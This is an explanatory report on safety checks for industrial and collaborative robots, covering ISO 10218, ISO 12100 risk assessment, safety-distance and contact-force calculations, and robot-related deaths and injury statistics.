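# Robots in unmodified workplaces and homes: the safety checks lost when no site is prepared

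## How industrial robots came to be fenced, and who checks a robot workplace

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves along three or more axes and works in a place the public does not normally enter. Installing one has usually meant changing the building. Fitters bolt the arm to the floor, fence off the area it can reach and add a gate with a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. Manufacturers now also sell general-purpose robots, some of them on wheels or legs, for unmodified spaces, meaning workplaces, homes and public places that nobody physically alters for the robot.

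The construction work also meant that, before the robot ran, somebody had to carry out a site review, a check of the place, the task and the people nearby. A robot that needs no construction removes that prompt for a review, though not necessarily the duty to do one.

### Why factories built fences

According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary and short history from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the engineer George Devol filed a patent for a programmable arm in 1954. His machine, the Unimate, stored step-by-step commands and could handle parts of up to 500 pounds (about 227 kg) at high speed. It went on show in Chicago in 1961, and General Motors used it in a die-casting plant.

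A machine like that plays back its commands even if a person is standing in the way, because it cannot detect people. A bystander also cannot easily guess where the arm will go next. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, warns that robots sweep through a large volume beyond their base and that some programmed movements happen so rarely that workers do not expect them. The simplest solution was a fence that kept people out of the arm's reach.

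Fencing was not a complete answer. OSHA's *Robotics* lists a federal safety alert from December 1984 about a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned between the robot's back end and a steel safety pole. In its manual, OSHA describes a similar accident and suggests two causes: perimeter guarding that let a person in without stopping the robot, and a badly placed pole that created a crushing hazard. The same chapter cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing and repair. People have a reason to be inside the fence during this work, so the fence protects passers-by much better than technicians.

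### The parties and what they sign

The manufacturer builds the arm, which on its own has no gripper and no task. The current robot safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) classes the arm as partly completed machinery. The complete machine is the robot application, which consists of the arm, tool, workpiece, program and supporting equipment. The distinction matters because the danger depends partly on what the arm carries. In one of ISO's examples, a small hot metal bolt is a more dangerous load than a large box of paper tissues.

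An integrator is the firm or person who turns the arm into an application by combining it with tools, guards and controls at a site. According to OSHA, the US version of the standard says the integrator must ensure that someone completes and documents a risk assessment before commissioning, and must give the results to the employer. OSHA wants a team that includes affected workers to do the assessment, and every member to sign it. If signing is awkward, the document should at least record that the members agreed.

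The integrator then runs site acceptance tests, which show whether the equipment performs as expected with the power supply, connections and surroundings it will have at the site. The employer verifies these tests before the first start. After that, the employer must keep the installation in the state that passed by repeating stopping tests, rechecking safety distances and comparing checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone has altered a safety setting.

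In Europe, the maker of a finished machine also signs a declaration of conformity and then affixes the CE mark, as Pilz's *Functional safety* describes. For a robot application, the maker is in practice usually the integrator.

OSHA's officers inspect or investigate robot workplaces, but they don't sign off on any step in this sequence. Their checklist calls for obtaining the risk assessment before evaluating the robot. An outside certifier may examine the safety functions of a robot or of a whole application, but OSHA presents this as optional.

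One firm can hold several of these roles. Some manufacturers integrate their own robots, and some employers do the integration themselves, in which case they have all of an integrator's duties.

### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

A risk assessment is the documented process of identifying hazards, estimating their risk and judging whether that risk has been reduced enough. The method comes from ISO 12100, a 2010 standard for machines of every kind. Its full text is available in Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100:2012* (2012), which adopts it unchanged as a national standard.

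The designer starts by setting the limits of the machine: its intended use, the misuse that people can be expected to attempt, the space it moves through, its working life. The limits also cover who will be nearby. Operators of neighbouring machines probably know the hazards. Office staff know the site rules but not the machine, and visitors, including children, may know neither. With the limits fixed, the designer

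1. identifies the hazards in each phase of the machine's life, from transport and installation to scrapping;
2. estimates the risk of each one, which combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is;
3. decides whether that risk needs reducing;
4. reduces it if so, and goes round again, since a remedy can bring a new hazard with it (the steel pole is a fair example).

The remedies have a fixed order. The first is inherently safe design, such as using less force, lowering speed and leaving no gap that can trap a hand. Safeguards come second, for risks that design cannot remove. They include guards, which are physical barriers such as fences, and protective devices such as light curtains, which stop the machine when a person breaks a beam. Information for users comes third, and includes signs, signals and a manual. The user's own measures, such as training, supervision and protective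 clothing, come after these, and the standard does not cover or rank them.

Two details of the ISO 12100 method matter for robots that arrive without an installation. The user is responsible for any extra protection needed because of site conditions the designer can't control. A manufacturer that has no specific information about the age, size or abilities of the people who will use the machine may rely on general information about the intended population, as ISO (2025) spells out in a draft revision. Someone can therefore carry out a proper ISO 12100 assessment at a desk by assuming a typical user and room.

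That is probably good enough for a bench drill, but OSHA asks for more with robots. Similar applications in the same plant should each have their own assessment, even when the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand next to a wall it could crush someone against, and another next to a walkway used by people who don't work with it. OSHA's worked example includes an arm installed under a ceiling light. The assessment has to cover the person who comes to change the lamp, a risk the manufacturer can't assess because it doesn't know the light is there.

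### Safety functions and performance levels

Many safeguards depend on electronics. A safety function is a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as the protective stop that halts an arm when the gate opens. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades how reliably such a function must work. The grades are called performance levels and run from a to e. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by a sensor maker, reproduces the scale:

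| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, under 10⁻⁴ |
| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, under 10⁻⁵ |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, under 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, under 10⁻⁶ |
| e | at least 10⁻⁸, under 10⁻⁷ |

Level d, the usual one for robots, allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A dangerous failure means that the stop would not work if somebody needed it, even if nobody is hurt. At the higher rate, a single robot running day and night would average one such failure about every 114 years, and a fleet of a thousand would have nearly nine a year.

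Engineers can only approximate the failure probability, according to *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019). The rating depends largely on how the circuit is built. In a single untested channel, one fault can disable the function, so the design cannot rate higher than level c. To reach level d, the designer has to add regular self-tests or a second channel that still works when the first has failed.

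Performance levels also do not account for the site. The required level comes from the risk assessment, and the rating then measures whether the safety function will work on demand, not whether anyone chose the right function for the room, so a scanner can be rated level d and still face the wrong doorway.

### What a standard is, and when it binds

A standard is a technical document that a committee has agreed on. ISO publishes one when at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a regulator makes it mandatory. Standards Malaysia says this of its own standards, and warns that compliance "does not of itself confer immunity from legal obligations".

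In practice, standards gain force indirectly. OSHA lists the US edition of the robot standard but notes that such documents are not OSHA regulations. The agency can still penalise an employer under its binding rules on machine guarding and hazardous energy, or under the employer's general duty to keep a workplace safe. In *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, the law firm Orr & Reno expects the agency to draw on its robot guidance when it does so. Contracts can also require compliance, and OSHA advises employers to write the standard into the integrator's statement of work. In the European Union, officials commission standards to fit the machinery law, and a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

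Standards can be hard to reconcile with the law. National bodies voted down a second draft of the new ISO 12100, and CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* describes a continuing dispute over the term "tolerable risk", which ISO uses but EU machinery law does not recognise. Another draft, DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), was open for public comment until September 2026. Meanwhile, the 2010 method remains in use.

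ISO 10218 is the central standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces its editions. ISO published Part 1, on the robot itself, in 2006, then revised it and added Part 2, on integration, in 2011. In 2016 it published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative applications, which are designed and validated for people to share the space while the robot moves. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced both parts and included most of the text of ISO/TS 15066.

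Hartmann and colleagues describe two changes to the checks themselves. The 2011 edition required level d for every robot's safety system. The new edition still requires this for most robots, but accepts level b for those with an arm of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm per second. Part 1 used to list situations that a manufacturer had to consider, including cleaning, maintenance and unexpected start-up. It now requires an assessment under ISO 12100 instead, and covers some of those situations in its design rules. Both parts apply only to industrial workplaces, so they do not cover homes or service robots used among the public.

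Britain has already withdrawn its version of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn internationally in spring 2027.

### Fences and certificates

ISO 10218 does not require a fence, though people often assume it does. Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, explains that a robot cell is an application with safeguards that protect people, which need not be guards, fences or cages. They can be scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions, if those suit the task. She works for Universal Robots, whose arms often run without fences, so she has an interest in the matter. But OSHA gives the same account in a chapter that relies on the 2011 text of the standard, listing light curtains, floor mats and scanners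 alongside fences.

Suppliers often claim compliance without a check by an independent laboratory. The European declaration of conformity is the manufacturer's own statement, and the US arrangement relies on the integrator's documents and on the employer to check them. One benefit Nelson Shea sees in the more explicit 2025 text is that companies that say they meet the standard can at least be compared.

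A fence keeps people away from the robot arm, and building one also requires a review of the site. Whoever orders the panels has to know how far the arm reaches, where the doors and walkways are, and how pallets get in and out. A light curtain requires much the same review, because someone has to work out how far from the arm to mount it.

The US standard calls for a documented risk assessment of each application before commissioning, whether or not the robot is fenced. But a contractor who has to measure the room to finish an installation will do so, while someone with nothing to install can more easily skip the assessment. This is an inference from how the work is done, and it has limits, since whoever placed the steel pole had presumably looked at the room too.

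The duty is also easy to miss. Nelson Shea warns that many companies buy equipment, put it together themselves and may not think that Part 2 applies to them. It does, because its requirements apply to anyone who does the integration. A warehouse manager who unpacks a robot and sets it a task may have become an integrator without realizing it. When nothing is built, it is unclear who should assess the workplace, and when.

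## A fenced robot cell: the checks an installation forces

With a fenced cell, the building work largely determines who assesses the workplace and when. For example, an imaginary warehouse buys an arm to lift 15 kg boxes off a conveyor and stack them on pallets, which a forklift driver then takes away. The figures are also invented, but the steps come from ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the robot standard written for integrators.

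### Limits, tasks and layout

The integrator starts with the limits of use. The warehouse operator has to state how heavy the boxes are, how fast they arrive, how high the stacks go and who will be working nearby. These details go into the order specification. They matter for safety because a 15 kg box that slips from the gripper at head height is dangerous even if the arm never touches anyone, and because a heavier box can make the arm take longer to stop.

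The risk assessment next covers the tasks that bring people to the cell. The 2011 edition listed ten, mainly operation, setting up and maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues count 22 in the new edition, including commissioning, changes to the application, software integration, reinstallation and disposal. In the warehouse, the integrator would ask who picks up a dropped box, who frees a jammed pallet and who wipes the sensor that detects boxes. The integrator has to get most of these answers by talking to the warehouse staff, and the risk assessment records them.

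The same document should also cover misuse. ISO 10218-2 covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as a worker climbing over the conveyor to avoid a long walk to the gate. An integrator who has never seen the building may not know that the walk is long.

The integrator then draws the layout. The drawing shows the full space the arm could reach and, within it, the restricted space to which mechanical stops or software limits confine the arm. The standard's layout clauses also deal with trapping, so the integrator looks for places where the arm could press someone against a pillar. Other clauses cover neighbouring robot cells, stability, lighting, power and environmental conditions. The drawing stays on file, and details of the restricted space go into the instruction handbook.

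### Guards and safety functions

Three sides of the cell are simple to fence, but the fourth is harder because it needs an opening that lets pallets out without letting people in. A common solution is a light curtain that the controller suspends for the few seconds a pallet takes to pass, which engineers call muting. The integrator then has to check that nobody can slip in beside the pallet, which depends on the width of this warehouse's pallets. ISO 10218-2 has an annex of guidance on such openings.

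Staff also need a gate. Opening it stops the arm, but a colleague might later close it and press reset without noticing that someone is still inside. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, calls for extra protection against a restart wherever a whole person can fit inside the guarded space. If no sensor monitors that space, the reset button must be out of reach from inside, including by reaching over, under, through or around the guard.

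For each safety function, the integrator records what triggers it, what it stops, its performance level and its settings. Hartmann and colleagues report that a new binding annex sets minimum performance levels for specific functions, and that another contains a form for recording the details.

### The safety-distance calculation

A light curtain does not hold anyone back. It protects people only if the arm has stopped by the time they reach it, so the integrator has to work out how far away to mount it. The current formula appears in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment:

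S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance, from the point where the curtain detects a person to the nearest point where the machine can hurt them.
- K is the speed of approach, which is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm.
- T is the total stopping time. It includes the response of the sensor and controller, the time the machine needs to stop and a tolerance.
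- DDS is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts.
- Z is a further allowance for such things as measurement error and weakening brakes.

Suppose the curtain and controller in the warehouse take 0.10 s to respond, the loaded arm takes 0.35 s to stop and the tolerance is 0.05 s. T is then 0.5 s. At hand speed, K × T would be 1.0 m. But when the hand-speed calculation gives a distance above 0.5 m, the standard lets the integrator use walking speed instead, as long as the result does not fall below 0.5 m. The figure becomes

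1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.8 m

before the allowances. If DDS and Z together came to 0.3 m, the curtain would have to stand 1.1 m from the nearest point that the arm or its box can reach.

The standard fixes the walking speed, but the stopping time T depends on the particular arm, its gripper, its load and its speed. An integrator who measures T has to use the highest of ten measurements. Pilz notes that calculating T is also acceptable for new machinery, so the value can come from data sheets, but someone still has to know which load and speed to look up.

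Suppose the warehouse switches to heavier boxes a year later, and the arm now needs 0.55 s to stop. T rises to 0.7 s and K × T to 1.12 m. The curtain is still where it was installed, so it is now 0.32 m too close.

The allowance for reaching also depends on the site. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the 2024 edition treats reaching over, through and under the curtain separately, and Pilz explains that the largest allowance applies. The edition also sets a minimum size for a surface to count as something a person can step on. A pallet left beside the curtain might count, and somebody standing on it could reach further over the top.

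The integrator must check the site against the method's limits. ISO restricts the method to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in half a second and could reach the arm before it stopped. The review therefore includes asking whether people have any reason to run there, for instance because the cell is on the way to an exit.

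In the warehouse, the base of the arm stays put. If the whole machine can move, it may also travel towards the person while it is stopping. When nobody can say which direction people will come from, the 2024 edition adds a term for this:

SM = v₀ × T − (d/2) × tm² + (a/2) × tc²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its braking rate, tm the time it spends braking, a any acceleration before the brakes act, and tc the response time of the safety controls. A machine that moves at a steady 1 m/s for 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.4 s has a braking rate of 2.5 m/s². The added distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m, which increases the 0.8 m to 1.1 m. Both figures exclude the allowances.

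ISO 10218-2 came out three months after the new ISO 13855, but it cites the 2010 edition, and a dated citation refers only to the edition named. Where a standard exists for a specific type of machine, it takes precedence over ISO 13855. On a strict reading, then, an integrator who follows the current robot standard should calculate distances by the older edition. Both editions multiply speed by time, so the 0.8 m is the same under either, though the allowances can differ.

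### Validation, handover and later changes

Before handover, the integrator has to show that the finished cell works as documented. In the warehouse, the integrator would open the gate while the arm swings a full box at top speed, time the stop, pass a test piece through the light curtain, try to reach the reset button from inside, and compare the safety settings with the risk assessment. These results make up the validation record.

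The 2011 edition prescribed validation methods in a binding table. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the new table is longer but only advisory, though validation remains compulsory. Experts gain some freedom to choose a suitable test, but buyers will probably find it harder to compare one integrator's validation with another's.

The integrator also writes the instruction handbook. It now has 23 subsections, up from ten, and must give the performance level, inputs, outputs and response time of each safety function. It must also cover emergencies, maintenance and how to move the arm without drive power, which rescuers may need to do if it traps someone. The employer keeps the handbook and trains people from it.

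The list of 22 tasks includes both changes to the application and reinstallation, so the first risk assessment should already cover them. When something changes, the employer has to recognize that it matters and either call the integrator back or do the integrator's work itself. The need for this is obvious when the fence is moved, because someone has to come and move it. A new stacking program or a heavier box requires no such visit, and the review of an ordinary cell is probably weakest for these changes.

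### What the 2025 edition changed

The largest change is in what the integrator assesses. The 2011 edition mainly covered the robot system, which is the arm, its tool and their equipment. The new edition covers the whole application, so here the integrator also assesses the boxes and the stacking program. ISO 10218-2 explains that "the sources of the hazards are frequently unique to each robot application". An arm that gets a new program may therefore need a new assessment.

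Part 1, for manufacturers, now sorts robots into two classes. Class I covers small, weak and slow arms, whose safety functions may be performance level b. Before putting an arm in this class, manufacturers must measure its maximum force by the method in a binding annex. An arm that stacks 15 kg boxes at a useful speed is Class II and needs level d.

Both parts name many more safety functions. With monitored standstill, the control system checks that an arm under power is staying still. Other functions limit the time or distance the arm takes to stop, which affects the distance calculation. Manufacturers used to have to publish measured stopping data for every robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, they now have to do so only for robots without the limiting functions, with data at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and reach. On newer arms, a function built in by the manufacturer replaces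 some of the measuring that the integrator used to do. Someone at the site still has to choose the limit, add the curtain's response time and put the curtain in the right place.

The cybersecurity requirements are entirely new. Manufacturers and integrators must assess whether someone could get into the control system and cause danger, and integrators must protect against unauthorised access. The handbook has to describe defences such as firewalls and tell the employer what to keep up to date. Anyone who can raise the arm's speed over a network can make the distance to the light curtain too short from outside the building.

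Hartmann and colleagues expect the edition to lengthen commissioning and raise engineering costs, even for simple applications. They also think the leading firms had already adopted much of it from the drafts. They based both views on reading the text and did not study any installations.

### Where the standard stops

ISO 10218-2 applies to industrial environments, meaning workplaces such as factories, warehouses and laboratories where the public is excluded or not reasonably expected. It does not cover places where the public or "non-working adults" have access. If the warehouse moved its cell to the front of a shop, the standard would no longer cover it, even with the same fence and the same boxes.

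The scope excludes several kinds of robot by name:

- service robots in places open to the public;
- consumer products for the home;
- medical and healthcare robots;
- robots that lift or carry people;
- military, police, underwater, airborne and space robots.

The published scope of Part 1, ISO 10218-1:2025, has nearly the same list.

ISO 10218-2 only partly covers mobile robots. The definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, but the standard leaves out hazards from the platform's movement. An integrator can use it to assess how the arm handles a box, but needs another standard for the drive across the warehouse. ISO 10218-2 also doesn't cover some narrower cases, including explosive atmospheres, molten metal and freezers too cold for the manufacturer's specifications.

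The exclusion of shops from ISO 10218-2 doesn't ban robots from them, and machinery, product and workplace law may still apply there. But the supplier can't use the standard to show that such an installation is safe, and the standard doesn't require anyone to work through the steps above.

### Deaths and injuries around robots

This review is imperfect, and people have died in guarded cells from early on. The first US robot death was in 1979 at a car plant, where an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The arm kept working, and it took 30 minutes for anyone to find the body.

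That account comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), still the most detailed count of robot-related deaths in the US. Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace safety. The official census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so he searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

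He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of these, 34 involved stationary robots and seven mobile ones. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person.

At least 24 of the 41 (58.5%) died during maintenance of the robot. Layne knew the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are small, unplanned jobs, and someone who expects to finish in a minute may be tempted to leave the power on.

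*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) examines the 1984 death of a man whom a robot pinned against a safety pole. He had 15 years' experience as a die-cast operator, and many at the company considered him among the best at working with its two robots, so inexperience is not a sufficient explanation. According to Layne's summary, he entered the cell without first shutting down the power.

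Layne's total is almost certainly too low, as he says himself, because his search could have missed descriptions that never mentioned a robot. EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had already identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015 when the institute announced its robotics centre. That is 20 more than Layne found, over a shorter period, so the count depends heavily on how researchers search and what they call a robot.

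The share of deaths in guarded cells is even less certain. Only ten descriptions (24.4%) mention a cell, cage or curtain, but many are too brief to show whether there was one. Layne treats this figure, like the maintenance share, as a minimum.

His count stayed at seven to nine deaths in each five-year period after 1997. Over roughly the same time, annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may well have fallen, but comparing American deaths with worldwide installations can't establish that.

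Newer figures cover mostly less serious injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state insurer's records by keyword and confirmed 1,076 claims after at least two people reviewed each of the 2,399 possible matches. About 85% involved no more than seven days off work, and one involved a death. More than a fifth were for strains and overexertion, such as a bad back from loading parts.

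Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think robot safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms. The fall might also reflect fewer workers near robots, better machines or less willingness to file a claim.

The Ohio study also recorded that the robot was in a cage in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, with no answer known for the other 590. These counts can't be used to compare the injury rates of caged and uncaged robots, because more than half the answers are missing and nobody knows how many of each Ohio had. The study classed the robots in three-quarters of claims as "collaborative", but this group probably includes many conventional arms, since the label was used for jobs as ordinary as welding and material handling, in data that go back to 2001.

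Fixed and mobile robots tend to cause different serious injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

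### The death of Wanda Holbrook

On 7 July 2015, Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance worker at a Michigan trailer hitch factory, was inspecting machinery in a robot cell with several sections. According to a complaint her husband later filed in federal court, quoted by Courthouse News, she was in section 140 or 150 when a robot from section 130 entered hers. It tried to place a hitch assembly in a fixture that already held one, and crushed her head between the two assemblies. Co-workers found her, and she was pronounced dead at the scene.

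There are two accounts of what went wrong, and both could be true. OSHA found that her employer, Ventra Main, was not using lockout when she entered the cell, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower sues equipment manufacturers*. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch off, usually with a padlock, so nobody can turn it back on while someone is inside. OSHA fined the company $7,000 in January 2016.

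Her husband sued the firms that he said had made the robots or helped to install and service the cell. According to Courthouse News, his complaint alleged that the robot should never have been able to enter section 140, and that safety doors meant to prevent robot movement had not worked.

The two accounts concern different checks. Lockout is part of the employer's maintenance work and depends on a worker doing the same thing every time. The integrator should settle questions of layout and design before handover, including whether a robot can reach into the next section and which robots stop when a particular door opens. The 2025 edition has clauses on adjacent cells and on span of control, ISO's term for the part of the machinery that a device acts on. If the complaint is accurate, a useful test would have been to open the door to section 140 and see whether the robot in section 130 could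 still enter it.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when several firms have built a cell. Two companies were dismissed from the case for reasons unrelated to whether the doors worked. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* reports that one robot maker left in 2019 because none of its machines had been involved. In September 2021, the judge dismissed the claims against the parts maker Flex-N-Gate, ruling that Michigan law barred them.

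In *Software Liability* (2022), the law firm Faegre Drinker noted that the court in the September 2021 decision also treated software as a product, which most courts had declined to do. The firm warned that the ruling might be an outlier. If other courts follow it, the supplier of a cell's control program could face the same kind of claim as the supplier of a faulty gate.

Holbrook's cell had safety doors, and specialist firms had worked on it, but she still died there. The statistics include deaths like hers but not the accidents that a review prevented, such as when a fence stopped a visitor or an integrator noticed a pillar on a drawing and moved the arm away from it. Most robots in Layne's period were conventional machines in cells, so most deaths would have involved such machines whether the cells were well designed or not. A fair test would compare injuries per hour of work near robots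 at sites with careful, careless and no reviews. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues had data on how good the reviews were or how many hours people spent near the machines. Their figures are good evidence that maintenance is the weak point, but they are little help in estimating how many lives the whole procedure has saved.

### The checks an installation forces

For the warehouse cell, the integrator and the employer between them had to make eleven checks:

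1. Limits of use: what the robot will handle, how heavy it is, how fast the robot will move and what nobody may use it for.
2. People: who comes near, including cleaners, drivers and visitors, and whether the public can get in.
3. Tasks and misuse: every job that brings someone close, from clearing a jam to dismantling the cell, and the shortcuts people are likely to take.
4. Layout: what the robot can reach, where it could trap someone and what the neighbouring machines do.
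5. Surroundings: whether the floor, power supply, lighting, temperature and network suit the robot.
6. Safeguards: which kind suits each side and opening, and how reliable each safety function has to be.
7. Stopping: how long the robot takes to stop with its real load and speed, and how far away people must be when the stop begins.
8. Entry and restart: whether the robot could start with someone inside, and how technicians cut the power and lock it off.
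9. Validation: tests of the finished application, in the place where it will run, before work begins.
10. Handover: instructions, remaining risks and training for the people who will use and maintain it.
11. Change: who notices a new load, tool, program or location, and who repeats the earlier checks.

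## A collaborative arm without a fence: the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066

In the warehouse cell, the light curtain stands far enough away for the arm to stop before anyone reaches it. An arm that works beside a person doesn't have that distance to stop in. Suppose a small arm at a workbench holds plastic housings while a worker drives in the screws. The arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg, the gripper and housing add 2 kg, and the worker's hands are within its reach all day.

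ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative applications, sets out how an arm like this can run without a fence. Its introduction calls for a comprehensive risk assessment of the workplace as well as the robot system. The contact limits also differ by body part, so someone has to find out which parts of a person's body this arm could hit at this bench.

### Four collaborative methods

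The 2016 text has four methods, which the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers lists in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017):

- Safety-rated monitored stop: the arm stands still, under power, while a person is in the shared space.
- Hand guiding: the person steers the arm directly with a hand-operated device.
- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors track the person, and the arm slows or stops so that it keeps a minimum distance.
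- Power and force limiting: the arm may touch the person, but the force and pressure of the contact stay under set limits.

Power and force limiting is the only method that allows an arm to bump into someone while following its own program. An integrator can combine methods. For example, the arm at the bench could run fast while nobody is near and slow to a safe contact speed when the worker sits down.

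The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting as collaborative methods. It now treats the monitored stop as a safety function, called monitored standstill, that a fenced robot can also have. This seems sensible, since an arm that stays still until people leave works much like an arm behind a gate.

### Speed and separation monitoring

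The minimum distance in this method is the protective separation distance. ISO/TS 15066 builds it up from six terms:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves towards the arm before the arm has stopped. If nobody measures the person's speed, the integrator assumes 1.6 m/s, as for the light curtain.
- Sr is how far the arm moves towards the person while the sensors and controller react.
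- Ss is how far the arm moves while it brakes.
- C is the allowance for reaching past the sensor, like DDS in the light-curtain formula.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the sensor's measurement of where the person is.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the position of the arm.

The main difference from the light-curtain calculation is that this one includes the arm's own travel. Suppose the gripper moves towards the worker at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 s. At 1.6 m/s, the worker covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking, which brings the total to 0.89 m. If the last three terms come to 0.3 m, the system has to begin reacting when the worker is 1.19 m away.

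The distance can be fixed or vary as the arm moves. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.15 s, and the distance falls to about 0.79 m. Slowing down further helps less and less, because the person may still be walking and the allowances remain. The method therefore suits a bench that people visit now and then, but not one where a worker's hands are on the housing, because the arm would never be allowed to move.

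A scanner cannot detect a person behind a stack of cartons, so the integrator has to check the lines of sight around the bench. That check is out of date as soon as someone moves the cartons.

### How fast an arm may hit someone

With power and force limiting, the integrator has to keep the arm slow enough that a collision stays under the force limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives this speed limit in full. It models the robot as a mass mR moving at speed v, the body part as a mass mH at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.

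1. On contact the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that speed is mR × v / (mR + mH).
2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is ½μv², where μ = (mR × mH) / (mR + mH). Physicists call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses.
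3. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk)

For the chest, DGUV lists a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for a brief impact, and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce from the specification has the same values and adds a body mass of 40 kg. For the robot, ISO/TS 15066 takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load. The arm at the bench therefore counts as 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg, and

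μ = (12 × 40) / (12 + 40) = 9.23 kg

v = 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) ≈ 0.58 m/s

At that speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling 16 cm, and the model's spring compresses by 11 mm. The force peaks about 0.03 s after contact, or about 0.004 s for a hand, which is lighter and stiffer. An arm that reacts only after detecting contact may be too late to reduce the first peak, so the limit applies to the speed before the collision.

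If the robot's effective mass were 40 kg instead, μ would be 20 kg and the limit about 0.40 m/s. This would more than triple the robot's mass but lower the speed limit by only a third, because a heavier robot pushes the person away more as well as squeezing harder. The limit for an infinitely heavy robot would still be 0.28 m/s.

The formula covers only the first squeeze, so that result doesn't show that heavy robots are nearly as safe as light ones. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot keeps much of its energy after the peak and can then push the person, perhaps into something hard. The formula also doesn't account for the robot falling over, which matters for machines on legs.

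### The pain study behind the pressure limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets two limits for each body region, one for total force and one for peak pressure. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) report in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. They recruited 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers. A machine pressed a square rod with rounded edges and a face of about 1.9 cm² against 29 points on each person's body. The force rose slowly, by 2 N per second at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle, and by 5 N per second at most other points. Participants pressed a button when the pressure began to hurt, and the rod withdrew.

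Pain thresholds varied widely. On the pad of the index finger of the weaker hand, the median person felt pain at 58 N, but a tenth of the group felt it by 35 N and another tenth only at 102 N or more. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than others, while age made little difference. In 12,047 measurements, the researchers saw 16 slight bruises, on ten people. For healthy adults under slowly applied pressure, pain therefore starts well before serious injury.

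The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so three-quarters of the volunteers reported pain at or below it. An arm pressing at exactly the pressure limit would cause most people slight pain, though probably no harm.

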